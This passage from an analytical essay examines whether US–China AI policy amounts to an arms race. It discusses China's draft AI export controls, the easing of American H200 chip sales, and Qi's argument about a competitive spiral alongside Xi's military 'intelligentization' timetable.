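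On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own in a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that the controls would apply when companies deploy restricted models overseas, but not when foreigners use a model through a website or app. They would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

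The exemptions make a military purpose less likely. China's greatest strength in AI is its open models, and the American armed forces could still download the ones already released. The draft would do more to keep unpublished know-how in Chinese companies and to give Beijing something to bargain with.

The American controls are therefore both a security measure and a commercial one, while the Chinese draft looks mostly commercial. Washington's November measures dealt with Chinese access to American chips, a different problem from the one in the October draft, so they may not have been retaliation for it, although the dates might suggest that. Even if they were, retaliation in trade policy would be part of an arms race only if it led one side to buy or build more weapons.

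Of the steps described here, the easing of H200 sales comes closest to restraint that gives up an advantage. The chips could help China train models with military uses, so selling them could reduce the American lead. But the United States did not ask China to limit its armed forces in return, and it expected to earn money from the sales. If Bessent is right that there have been few orders, the United States has also given up little so far.

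### Chinese statements about an arms race

Qi reports that Chinese officials have repeatedly said China does not seek an AI arms race with other countries, but argues that a competitive spiral is likely anyway. Without trust or good communication, both sides fear falling behind and invest faster. Each tends to see the other's new deployments as pressure and devotes "equivalent or greater resources to catching up". Qi warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

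The official statements and Qi's argument can both be true, because a government may not want an arms race and still end up in one, as in a security dilemma. Qi thinks the situation is worse than that, because both countries hope to use AI to improve their position, not just preserve the existing balance. If Qi is right, reassurance would not be enough to stop the competition, which would be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, and harder to resolve.

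Official denials are weak evidence because, sincere or not, they help China by presenting the United States as the country that is racing. Qi's account is somewhat more credible because it departs from the official emphasis and assigns responsibility to both sides. But Qi gives no example of a Chinese purchase that followed an American one, or the reverse.

Qi's phrase "equivalent or greater" is also a strong claim. The increases never stop if each side fully matches the other's, but they die away if each responds with half as much, as in the stable case of Richardson's equations. China's official defence budget shows no sign so far of matching the very large American drone request, although hidden spending might match it.

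Xi's instructions to the armed forces are more revealing than the denials. According to Qi, Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese military's term for building AI into its forces and command. The wider plan is to largely modernise the armed forces by 2035 and make them world-class by mid-century. A general under such orders has to buy AI whatever diplomats say about arms races. But a timetable that runs for decades is not a response to each new American programme, just as Germany's naval laws were not a response to each British ship. The evidence for an arms race would be stronger if Xi brought the dates forward after a particular American deployment, or moved them back after an American concession.
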